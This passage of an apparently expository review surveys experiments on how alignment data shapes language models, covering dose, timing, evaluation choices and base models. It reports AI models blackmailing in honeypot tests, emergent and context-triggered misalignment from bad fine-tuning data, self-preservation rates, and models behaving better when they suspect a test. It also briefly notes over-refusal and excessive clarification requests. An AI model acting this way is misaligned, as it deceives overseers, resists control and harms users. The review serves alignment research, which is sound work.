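Suppose a model shows a preference 50 percent of the time with neither added documents nor fine-tuning, 60 percent with documents only and 55 percent with fine-tuning only. If the two effects add up, the model will show the preference 65 percent of the time with both. A rate of 80 percent would mean an interaction of 15 percentage points.

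There were 12 tests, one for each combination of six models and two values. The interaction averaged about 6 points and was clearly positive in six tests, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama had an interaction of 16 points for pro-America values but none for affordability. Mistral-Nemo had one of 20 points for affordability and almost none for pro-America values. On three models, the pro-America documents had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them.

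In this replication, therefore, the documents mostly changed the models' values directly, so a developer still can't predict the final behavior from the fine-tuning data alone. But the stronger claim, that documents change the effect of the fine-tuning data, holds only for some models and values. Baines and colleagues also found in their main experiments that a little conflicting fine-tuning data can override the documents.

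### Anthropic's documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues varied the documents and kept the fine-tuning fixed. They trained Claude base models on documents about Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned them on a generic set of chats that mainly taught the chat format.

They included fiction because they suspect that Claude learned what to expect of AI systems from science fiction, where AI often behaves badly. A model that treats the email honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story may continue it with blackmail. To change that expectation, they had a pretrained model write stories in which an AI acts in line with the constitution. Fourteen million tokens of these stories were enough to lower the misalignment rate significantly, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

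The researchers later added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) about AI characters with good "mental health", who, for example, set boundaries or stay calm in difficult conversations. Compared with the other documents alone, this reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories also increased the total dose, so some of the improvement may have come simply from having more data. Kutasov and colleagues think any stories about kind and ethical AI might work. With a large mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

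Kutasov and colleagues also measured blackmail at several doses of documents. A corpus of more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The smaller datasets weren't random subsets of the larger ones and had a slightly different mix of documents. They don't expect this to matter much, and it probably doesn't change the overall trend, but it makes the exact shape of the curve less certain. Baines and colleagues avoided this problem by making each smaller dataset the first part of the next larger one. Even their smallest dataset covers every part of the rules they wanted to teach.

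These doses are much larger than the 3 million tokens of advice that brought Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate to about 1 percent. The two results don't show how much more efficient one dataset is than the other, because the starting checkpoints and tests differ and the datasets didn't reach the same rate. Still, a developer who only wanted to stop blackmail would probably try the advice data first. The documents have the broader purpose of teaching the model the whole constitution.

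Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether documents work better than chats with the same content. To make each chat, Claude wrote a user question that a document could answer, and a lightly rephrased version of the document was the reply. The two formats therefore had similar content and length, unlike those in the animal-compassion experiment.

Models trained on documents recalled facts about the constitution better and made up fewer false ones. Their advantage was much smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while chats might teach the assistant to make things up when asked about the topic. The comparison is good evidence that documents teach knowledge more efficiently, but weaker evidence about behavior because it didn't include the honeypots.

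### Adding documents early or late

Tice and colleagues tested whether the timing of the documents matters. In their main experiment, they trained the model on 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI, spread across pretraining and midtraining. They also trained one model on only 500 million such tokens, all in midtraining (the last 9 percent of its training), and another on 500 million after midtraining, in a short extra stage that also repeated some of the midtraining data.

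Before post-training, the documents had the largest effect when they were added late. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model trained on them at the very end. Using eleven times as much data made a difference of only 2 points. Even that could be chance, because each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and the researchers did only one per condition. Their error bars show how much the results vary with the wording of the questions, not how much they vary between training runs.

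Dose and timing changed together, so the result has two possible explanations. Late documents may have more effect per token, or 500 million tokens may be close to the plateau regardless of when the model is trained on them. Training a model on 500 million document tokens early and none later would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, late insertion lets the developer try different documents without repeating the pretraining. It also reduced the model's abilities less. The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49 to 47 percent with late documents and to 45 percent with documents throughout.

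These results come from multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. When OpenAI trained a different model on some of the same documents, it found no clear effect on tests with tools.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced a mix of safety data, including rewritten harmful texts and examples of refusals. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and added the safety data after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens. Until then, they trained the models only on text that was already safe. An earlier start also meant a larger dose of safety data, but it didn't always make the model safer. With ordinary text generation, the models that started on safety data after 20 or 60 percent were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. Starting at the beginning was best with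 a generation method that abandons a response if the model predicts that the response is turning harmful.

The best-controlled comparison supports adding data early, at least for some behaviors. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10 percent of the documents in a 500-billion-token pretraining corpus. In each reflection, an AI assistant comments on the preceding text in light of a constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens each and total about 2.7 billion tokens. One 3-billion-parameter model received them throughout pretraining, and another received them only near the end. The training loss was computed on the same tokens for both models, so the dose was equal and only the timing differed.

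The model trained on the reflections throughout followed the constitution better. It also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections. For smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. But models trained on the reflections late resisted jailbreaks as well or better.

These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Tice and colleagues. Late data may be enough when the test resembles the training documents or mainly requires refusing, while early data may help the model apply values to unfamiliar situations. The type of data could also explain the difference, because the reflections are in the assistant's own voice and the documents describe AI systems from the outside. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits of their method shrank when the later fine-tuning data differed in style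 from the reflections, so the best time to add alignment data may depend on what fine-tuning the developer plans to do afterward.

### Costs outside the reported dose

The number of tokens in a document corpus can greatly understate the amount of training. The largest corpus size that Baines and colleagues used for both of their main sets of values is 47.5 million tokens per set. They report this dose as 190 million tokens because the model reads every document four times. They also mix in an equal amount of ordinary text so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities, which brings the midtraining stage to 380 million tokens. An efficiency ratio can therefore differ by up to a factor of eight depending on which of these figures it uses.

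Generating the corpus also takes extra work. In that experiment, a model drafted and then rewrote each document, and a judge model rejected about a fifth of the results. The first model therefore wrote about 2.5 documents for each one kept, not counting the planning and judging.

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents and then on chats, aiming to give it a set of positive traits. Most of the chats resembled Anthropic's difficult advice. The researchers tested the model in four unfamiliar settings, including the email honeypot and conversations in which it played a therapist to a delusional client. The chats improved results in all four settings, and the documents helped in most of them, often adding to the improvement from the chats. The researchers didn't measure a dose-response curve, so the study provides no efficiency ratio, but it shows that the combination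 can work on a large commercial model.

Getting the documents to work took many weeks of staff time. Early versions often badly damaged the model's abilities. Others taught it to list the right values without acting on them, so testing only its knowledge would have made the documents look effective before they were. The researchers think it helped to start from a pretrained checkpoint rather than one already trained to chat, and to explain in each document why the AI acted as it did. They also removed repeated plots, such as a character who criticizes Gemini and then realizes Gemini was right. They didn't test most of these changes separately.

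The chats were easier to get right, but they had similar problems. In one early dataset, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification about everything, even "What is 1+1?". More data of that kind would probably have made the problem worse. The Google DeepMind researchers recommend that developers with limited money save the most expensive model for criticizing and rewriting the data. That step also mattered most for Anthropic's advice data.

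## Experiments that change the evaluation

The same set of trained models can produce different dose-response curves, depending on which questions the models answer and how a judge scores the answers. Many of the experiments that show this use bad data instead of good, so their curves rise with the dose, but alignment data raises the same measurement problems.

### Harm, compliance and nonsense

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models for five epochs. They measured harmfulness with Llama Guard and compliance with a judge from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

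In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, Llama Guard's harmfulness score fell between the first epoch and the last, while the other judge's compliance score rose overall. That can happen if a model stops refusing but its answers are too incoherent to help anyone. A researcher who used only one judge would conclude that longer training had made the model safer or less safe, depending on the judge. The two scores agreed better in the larger models, perhaps because their answers were more coherent.

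The choice of harmful questions can also reverse a conclusion. After training on math problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness rate well below its original rate on the SORRY-Bench questions, but above it on a set of 500 questions picked for their clearly harmful intent.

Incoherent answers are the hardest to score. Suppose a model has trained on so many multiple-choice questions that it responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with the letter C. The answer contains nothing dangerous and doesn't comply with the request, so it is safe by either definition. But the model might have given the instructions if it could still write a paragraph.

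Llama Guard tended to mark such answers unsafe instead. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a harmfulness rate of 27 percent before fine-tuning. The rate was 49 percent after training on multiple-choice science questions and 5 percent after training on true-or-false questions. Both datasets tended to make models answer safety questions with a single letter or word, so neither figure is good evidence of whether the model would help a criminal.

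A researcher can also exclude incoherent answers from the harmfulness rate. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful answers, 40 harmless ones and 50 incoherent ones. Its harmfulness rate is 10 percent if the incoherent answers count as safe, 60 percent if they count as unsafe, and 20 percent if the researcher excludes them.

Dropping incoherent answers creates a problem at high doses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that when an intervention is strong enough to destroy a model's fluency, few coherent answers remain, and the misalignment rate can fall for reasons unrelated to alignment. The end of the curve then looks like an improvement even though the model is breaking down. Plotting the share of coherent answers at every dose would reveal this. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how badly another language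 model predicts the text.

### How much bad data a model tolerates

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In experiments that vary the amount of bad data, the dose is usually the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning set. The response is the share of misaligned answers to open-ended questions, often eight from the original study.

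*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. In each set, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the examples were correct. The paper used three seeds for each version and tested obvious and subtle errors separately in every domain except code.

Their paper gives three conflicting accounts of its results. The abstract reports that 10 to 25 percent bad data dramatically harms a model's performance in the domain but not its moral alignment. The results section calls both effects insignificant. The conclusion states that performance and safety both drop dramatically when just 10 percent of the data is bad.

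The threshold for alignment is also unclear. The results section and the discussion put it at 50 percent correct data, but the caption of the alignment plot says effects became noticeable only beyond 75 percent bad data, with no effect for code. The caption describes the measurements most directly, so the safest reading is that alignment did not noticeably decline until about three-quarters of the data was bad.

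The comparison at small doses also lacks a control. The point for 100 percent correct data is the original GPT-4o, which had no fine-tuning. If the model trained on 90 percent correct data does worse, the cause could be the incorrect 10 percent or the fine-tuning itself. Training a model on 6,000 correct examples would distinguish the two.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at OpenAI, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 75 percent of the data was insecure code, but 25 percent was enough when the bad data was subtly wrong health advice. The share of bad data that is safe therefore depends on the kind of bad data, even for one model and one test.

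### Changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for changes in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In 2026, a small exploratory experiment did this with two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on medical advice of which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent was bad. It compared their activations with those of a model trained only on good advice, and treated the difference at 100 percent bad advice as the full effect.

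At 5 percent bad advice, the activations had already moved 28 percent of the way, and at 10 percent, 45 percent. Judges who read the models' answers to the original test questions flagged a meaningful share only at 100 percent bad advice. They began to notice misalignment at 50 percent when the questions were optimized to bring it out.

This result alone deserves little weight because it comes from two small models of one family, one kind of bad data and very little computing power. The activation measure also detects any change, not just misalignment. A model that had only learned some false medical claims would differ from one trained on good advice, and two models trained on the same good advice would also differ somewhat from each other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that narrow training leaves recognizable marks in a model's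 activations, and that mixing in unrelated chats weakens them.

The gap between activations and behavior is more credible because Wang and colleagues also found one, in a much larger model and with a more specific measure. They broke activations down into separate features and found a "toxic persona" feature that is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, so it isn't just a by-product of training on unusual text. The feature became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code or bad health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero.

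No single feature is a complete measure, though. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a later OpenAI paper, found that emergent misalignment also involves a decrease in other features, and that strengthening some of them can realign a model. It also isn't obvious what activation level should worry a developer, whereas a misalignment rate is easier to interpret.

### How a cut-off can create a threshold

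The gap could partly result from how judges score answers. Typically, a judge model gives each answer 0 to 100 points for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 and is coherent. If an answer drops from 80 points to 40, it has become much worse, but the misalignment rate stays the same.

In an invented example, a model's average score falls by half a point for each percentage point of bad data, and individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the misalignment rate at two cut-offs.

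| Share of bad data | Average score | Rate with a cut-off of 30 | Rate with a cut-off of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 67.5 | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 55 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 75% | 42.5 | 10.6% | 77.3% |
| 100% | 30 | 50.0% | 97.7% |

The average score falls by the same amount at every step. But with a cut-off of 30, the model seems unaffected until half the data is bad, and then it deteriorates quickly. If a researcher collected 400 answers at each dose, probably none would score below 30 at a dose of 25 percent, and only two or three would at 50 percent. With a cut-off of 50, the apparent threshold comes much earlier.

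Researchers have made the same argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted many of those jumps with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. Some jumps remain even with continuous measures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers still fell into two distinct groups, depending on the random seed, when the researchers replaced a pass-or-fail score with a continuous one. A threshold in a misalignment curve could therefore be real, but a researcher should check the average scores before believing it.

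Moving the cut-off rarely changes the direction of an effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs between 20 and 40 to 509,453 scored answers, and the direction of the change was consistent in more than 96 percent of runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used cut-offs from 50 to 90, which changed the misalignment rates but not the trends from before to after fine-tuning.

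Horizontal comparisons are more sensitive to the cut-off because they depend on the dose at which the rate reaches a target. In the invented example, the rate reaches 10 percent at a dose of 74 percent bad data when the cut-off is 30, and at a dose of 34 percent when it is 50. An efficiency ratio between two datasets could also change with the cut-off if their scores have different spreads.

Combining many behaviors into one rate can hide changes too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. They asked the resulting models the eight standard questions and tested them on 3,202 items about eight behaviors, including deception and discrimination. For each behavior, they measured how far training had moved the model from its original rate toward 100 percent.

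Scores on the standard questions correlated strongly (0.84) with the overall size of the change. But models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions while moving 18 percent of the way toward always discriminating. Models trained on one of the mathematics datasets also scored zero but moved 31 percent of the way toward always deceiving. For 21 percent of dataset pairs, the two measures differed on which dataset was worse. This may be partly because Domingues and colleagues didn't put the standard questions to the original models, so they compared a final rate on one test with a change on the other.

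### Questions that recall the bad data

A low misalignment rate can also mean that the test never creates the conditions in which the model misbehaves. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. They asked each model the eight standard questions twice, once unchanged and once with a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The system prompt resembles the coding tasks in the training data but doesn't ask for anything harmful.

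| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, GPT-4o appears to tolerate training data that is 90 percent insecure code. When the same models are tested with the coding prompt, 20 percent insecure code has almost the same effect as 90 percent. A claim about how much bad data a model tolerates is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

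The models could learn to misbehave only around code because all the code in the training data was insecure and all the chats were fine. In OpenAI's mixtures, secure code replaced some of the insecure code, so the model couldn't tell from the topic which kind of answer to produce. That may be why Wang and colleagues saw some misalignment on standard questions at 75 percent insecure code, though they also used a different judge and more questions.

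A second experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows how specific the condition can be. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

These results make the early changes in activations look more meaningful. Dubiński and colleagues found that even 5 percent insecure code led to some misalignment when the coding prompt was used. At the same dose, Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise without any change in behavior. The rise may have reflected misbehavior that the standard questions didn't elicit, although nobody has measured the feature and this misbehavior in the same models.

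The averages also hide some odd curves. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish, its misalignment rate with the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. To check this, they trained six models at each of three doses, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point didn't overlap. A logistic curve can't fit this pattern, and a test with only that question would make a larger dose of bad data look safer.

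### The repair dose

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment can try to repair the model with good data. The repair dose is the number of good examples needed to restore normal behavior. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples in total, its misalignment rate on this test was 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice left the rate at 0.5 percent.

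The repair also works with a wide range of data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned open models by training them on bad answers covering three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing a text. They then trained the models on good answers for each combination of topic and task. Most combinations brought the misalignment rate close to zero on 240 varied prompts, whichever task had caused the misalignment.

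Wang and colleagues found a slower recovery when they measured more kinds of misbehavior, using 179 prompts. Some rates of misbehavior took much longer than 35 steps to fall, and some hadn't returned to normal after 180. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on an unrelated topic seems to stop the misbehavior from spreading without fully removing the original tendency to write insecure code.

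Dubiński and colleagues used much larger repair doses. They trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chats with helpful, harmless and honest answers. After 10,000 chats, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, it still gave them 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times as often as without it. The original GPT-4o never did.

The two studies are compatible. Wang and colleagues measured the model's default behavior, and Dubiński and colleagues also found that the default recovers. But helpful chats are mostly unlike the coding tasks on which the model learned to misbehave, so training on these chats does less to change its behavior on those tasks. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad data creates both a general tendency to misbehave and one tied to particular contexts, and that a repair can remove the general tendency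 without fully removing the other.

The remaining misalignment is small, at 0.41 percent. With the same coding prompt, GPT-4o trained on 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time, so the 10,000 chats had probably removed most of the context-dependent misalignment too. But even one misaligned answer in about 240 could matter a lot in a coding product with millions of users. Training on secure code might remove the rest with far fewer examples, because it shows the model how to behave in the affected context. OpenAI's experiment used secure code but not the coding prompt, so it doesn't show whether this works.

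At each dose, a repair curve should therefore report the misalignment rate on standard questions, the rate on the same questions in contexts that recall the bad data, and how often the model still does what the bad data taught it. The repair dose is the largest dose needed for any of these three measures. Standard questions need the smallest dose, so a curve based only on them underestimates the repair dose.

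A repair is harder to measure when the developer doesn't know what the bad data looked like. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on facts that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, which was meant to keep the model from taking on that persona in normal use. Without a system prompt, most versions of the model rarely or never called themselves Hitler. But an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters, which a developer would be unlikely to think of testing, often brought the persona back.

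The good examples should also resemble the bad ones in everything except quality. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with risky financial advice and seemed to repair it with only 40 examples of safe advice. The repaired model also resisted a second round of training on risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again, and they report that the rapid repair largely disappeared. The caption of their corrected plot still describes a trend toward realignment, so the size of the length effect is unclear. Even so, 40 examples is probably too low an estimate of the dose needed for repair.

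### Suspicion of being tested

A model might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes two ways to measure this suspicion. Researchers can count how often a model raises the possibility of a test without being prompted, or ask it to tell test transcripts from real ones. More realistic scenarios may not eliminate the suspicion, because many alignment tests involve high-stakes work that developers probably don't yet give to models, and a model that knows this has good reason to doubt the scenario.

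*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort a dose-response curve if that suspicion changes with the dose. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs when it believes the scenario and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10 percent of runs, the measured misalignment rate is 18 percent. If alignment data makes it suspect a test in 70 percent of runs, the measured rate falls to 6 percent, even though the model still misbehaves just as often when it believes the scenario. Training on staged temptations, like Anthropic's honeypot transcripts, might have this effect by teaching the model to recognize them. The advice data seems less likely to, since the user faces the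 dilemmas in it rather than the model.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better because they suspect they are being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarizes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, in which models misbehaved more when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) altered the activations of a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model to make it more suspicious of being tested, and its self-preservation rate fell from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. Altering them to reduce suspicion made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the unaltered model used words that indicate suspicion in only 0.8 percent of its responses. Suspicion probably confounds the results much more for models that often suspect a test. Claude Haiku 4.5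 suspected one in 42.6 percent of its responses, and its self-preservation rate was only 12.7 percent. The researchers couldn't alter its activations, so they couldn't tell whether it was well behaved or just cautious during a test.

Researchers who compare alignment datasets could report how often the model voices suspicion at each dose, along with the misalignment rate in runs where it voices none. This only partly solves the problem, because a model can be suspicious without mentioning it, and the runs without voiced suspicion may involve different scenarios from the rest. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that behavior within a test can't show whether a model is aligned or behaves well only under test conditions. This applies whether the model is acting strategically or has learned habits that depend on features of the test. Changing a model's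 suspicion directly, as in the Nemotron experiment, can avoid this problem, but it requires access to the model's activations and can have side effects on its behavior.

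## Experiments that cross datasets with base models

A developer who reads that one alignment dataset beats another usually wants to train a different model from the one in the experiment. To find out whether the ranking still holds, a researcher needs to run a grid, training every base model on every dataset with the same dose and the same test each time.

### What a grid measures

Statisticians split each result in a grid into parts:

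response = overall average + dataset effect + model effect + interaction + noise

The dataset effect is the difference between a dataset's average result across all the models and the overall average. The model effect is the same difference for a model, averaged across all the datasets. The interaction is what these two effects leave unexplained for a particular pair of dataset and model, apart from chance. If it is zero for every pair, all the models rank the datasets in the same order.

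In an invented example, two models have these harmfulness rates after training:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 14% | 8% |

Dataset A is better for model 1 and dataset B is better for model 2. Averaged over the models, the datasets differ by one point (10 against 9 percent), so each dataset effect is half a point. The interaction is 2.5 points in every cell. In a two-by-two grid, the datasets' ranking reverses between models whenever the interaction is larger than the dataset effect.

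Researchers often report the share of the variation that each part explains, based on squared differences from the average. Here the interaction explains 71 percent, the models 26 percent and the datasets 3 percent. But if both of model 2's rates were 30 points higher, the models would explain 98 percent and the interaction 2 percent, and the datasets' ranking would still flip between the models. A small interaction share is therefore reassuring only if the datasets' share is much larger than it.

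Kim and Kim's experiment crosses three styles of refusal with four models. On harmless but alarming prompts, with 256 safety examples, the style explains 83 percent of the variation, the model 12 percent, and interaction and noise together 5 percent. That is why the explanation-only style came first on every model. The other two styles differed by only 2.5 points on average, so even this small interaction reversed their order on Qwen. With 2,048 examples, interaction and noise explain 10 percent, but those two styles are 11 points apart on average and come in the same order on all four models.

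Sometimes the ranking of two datasets really does flip between base models. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes an attempt to stop models that interpret images from making things up in response to misleading prompts. The researchers generated one training dataset with LLaVA and another with Qwen, then trained each model on both. Each model tended to do best with the data it had generated itself, so neither dataset was better overall, though the other model's data still helped.

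A grid needs several seeds per cell, because a researcher can't separate the interaction from noise with only one training run in each. It also needs more than one dose to show whether an efficiency ratio carries over from one base model to another. In Li and colleagues' midtraining study, for example, documents helped both Qwen models at every dose, but by different ratios.

### Ten models and ten datasets

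In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest grids of base models and datasets. They fine-tuned base models on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, which cover general instruction-following, coding, mathematics and older language tasks such as reading comprehension. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and were developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese. The main results are for ten models on 12 benchmarks.

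Some datasets raised or lowered scores almost everywhere. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction datasets, usually raised them, while the older language tasks lowered them on most benchmarks. Models from the same family responded similarly, and the main language of a model's pretraining data made surprisingly little difference.

Harada and colleagues nevertheless call the effects of training datasets "highly model-specific". For each model, they compared the effects of every pair of datasets. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and opposite effects on another. Relationships between benchmarks were much more stable across models. For example, a dataset that raised scores on one math test usually raised scores on the other, whichever model they used.

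They also combined all the models' results into one table and found that about five underlying patterns explain more than 90 percent of the variation. They take this as a sign that the datasets affect different models in similar ways, but I think it is weak evidence. The table, as they describe it, has one column per benchmark, so the result mostly shows that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. The invented example has only one test, so a single pattern would explain all the variation even though the ranking flips.

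None of these results shows how large the interaction is relative to the dataset effect. Some of the interaction may come from the training settings. Harada and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size in preliminary experiments on only Llama 3, then used the same settings for every model. A dataset might do badly on another model because the learning rate was wrong for that model.

In a limited test of dose on three of the models, training on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over training on 1,000. This resembles the plateau in the safety experiments, although the benchmarks here mostly measure knowledge and skills.

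### OpenDataArena and its efficiency measure

*OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers more datasets but fewer models. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models on more than 120 public datasets and tested them on 22 benchmarks. They ranked the datasets separately for each of the two Qwen models and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

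| Domain | Correlation between rankings on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| Math | 0.90 |
| Science | 0.35 |
| Code | 0.28 |
| General | −0.32 |

A developer could choose a math dataset using the older model and expect it to do well on the newer one. In the other domains, the older model's ranking would be a poor guide, even though both models come from the same company. The math datasets also differed greatly in quality, so a moderate interaction between dataset and base model would rarely change their order. The general datasets had more similar scores, so their order changes more easily.

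The negative correlation for general datasets could come from how the datasets were selected, so it doesn't necessarily mean that data that is good for one model is bad for the other. OpenDataArena suggests that Qwen3 had already learned most of what the general datasets teach, but it included only datasets that ranked in the top 50 on at least one model. This removes the datasets that do badly on both models, and many of those that remain do well on only one. If two rankings of 120 datasets were unrelated, the datasets in the top 50 of either would have a correlation of about −0.4. The result for general datasets is therefore compatible with unrelated rankings. Because this selection pushes correlations down, it makes the math result more impressive.

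OpenDataArena also defines a measure of data efficiency:

data efficiency = (score after fine-tuning − score before) / number of examples

Plots of this measure against the final score show stable relationships between the Qwen and Llama models in math, code and general tasks. In science the points are scattered, and datasets that were efficient for Qwen often did little for Llama, or the reverse. The researchers think this is because the models differ too much in their existing knowledge of science.

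The measure favors small datasets whenever returns diminish. Suppose that D thousand examples of dataset X raise a score by 40 · D/(D + 10) points, and that D thousand examples of dataset Y raise it by 20 · D/(D + 10), so X gains twice as much at every dose. With 100,000 examples, X gains 36 points, or 0.36 per thousand examples. With 1,000 examples, Y gains 1.8 points, or 1.8 per thousand, and so looks five times as efficient. Cutting X to 1,000 examples would raise its figure to 3.6 per thousand, twice Y's, even though its total gain would fall to 3.6 points.

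This happens with any curve that is steepest at the start and then flattens. A vertical or horizontal comparison would avoid the problem. OpenDataArena acknowledges part of the problem when it warns against choosing datasets for extreme efficiency, because very small ones often have lower final scores. LIMO, a small math dataset, even made the Llama model worse at math.

Two other features of the measure affect comparisons between models. It counts examples rather than tokens, so a response in the OpenThoughts3 dataset, where the average length is more than 14,000 tokens, counts the same as a one-line answer. For the same final score, it is also higher for a model that started with a lower score. The dataset with the best math results on both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 raised Llama's average from 16.0 to 74.5 and Qwen's from 39.7 to 77.4. By this measure, the dataset was 55 percent more efficient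 on Llama, although Qwen's final score was slightly higher.

These two grids leave the main question about alignment data open. Nearly all of their benchmarks test capabilities; the closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. OpenDataArena's plans include separate rankings for alignment data. Rankings of safety datasets might carry over from one model to another better than capability rankings do, since refusing a harmful request is a simple behavior that most models can learn. They might also carry over worse, because many models have already had different kinds of safety training. A dataset that balances safety and over-refusal well in one model could make another refuse far too much.

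### Safety data on four models

*SafeMERGE* varied the dose of a single dataset across four chat models. It fine-tuned each model on samples of different sizes from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data and measured the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests. The column for zero examples shows each model's result before this training.

| Model | 0 examples | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
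|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 8.9% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 15.5% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The best dose was 1,000 examples for both Llama models and 500 for both Qwen models. A developer who found the best dose on Llama and used it on Qwen would get rates less than a point above Qwen's lowest. Using 2,500 examples made almost no difference on Llama but raised the Qwen rates by 2.4 and 2.9 points from their lowest values.

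The models also differ in how much the data helps. With 500 examples, the unsafe rate fell by more than half on three of the four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1, no dose reduced it that much. An efficiency ratio based on halving the unsafe rate could therefore be calculated only for the other three.

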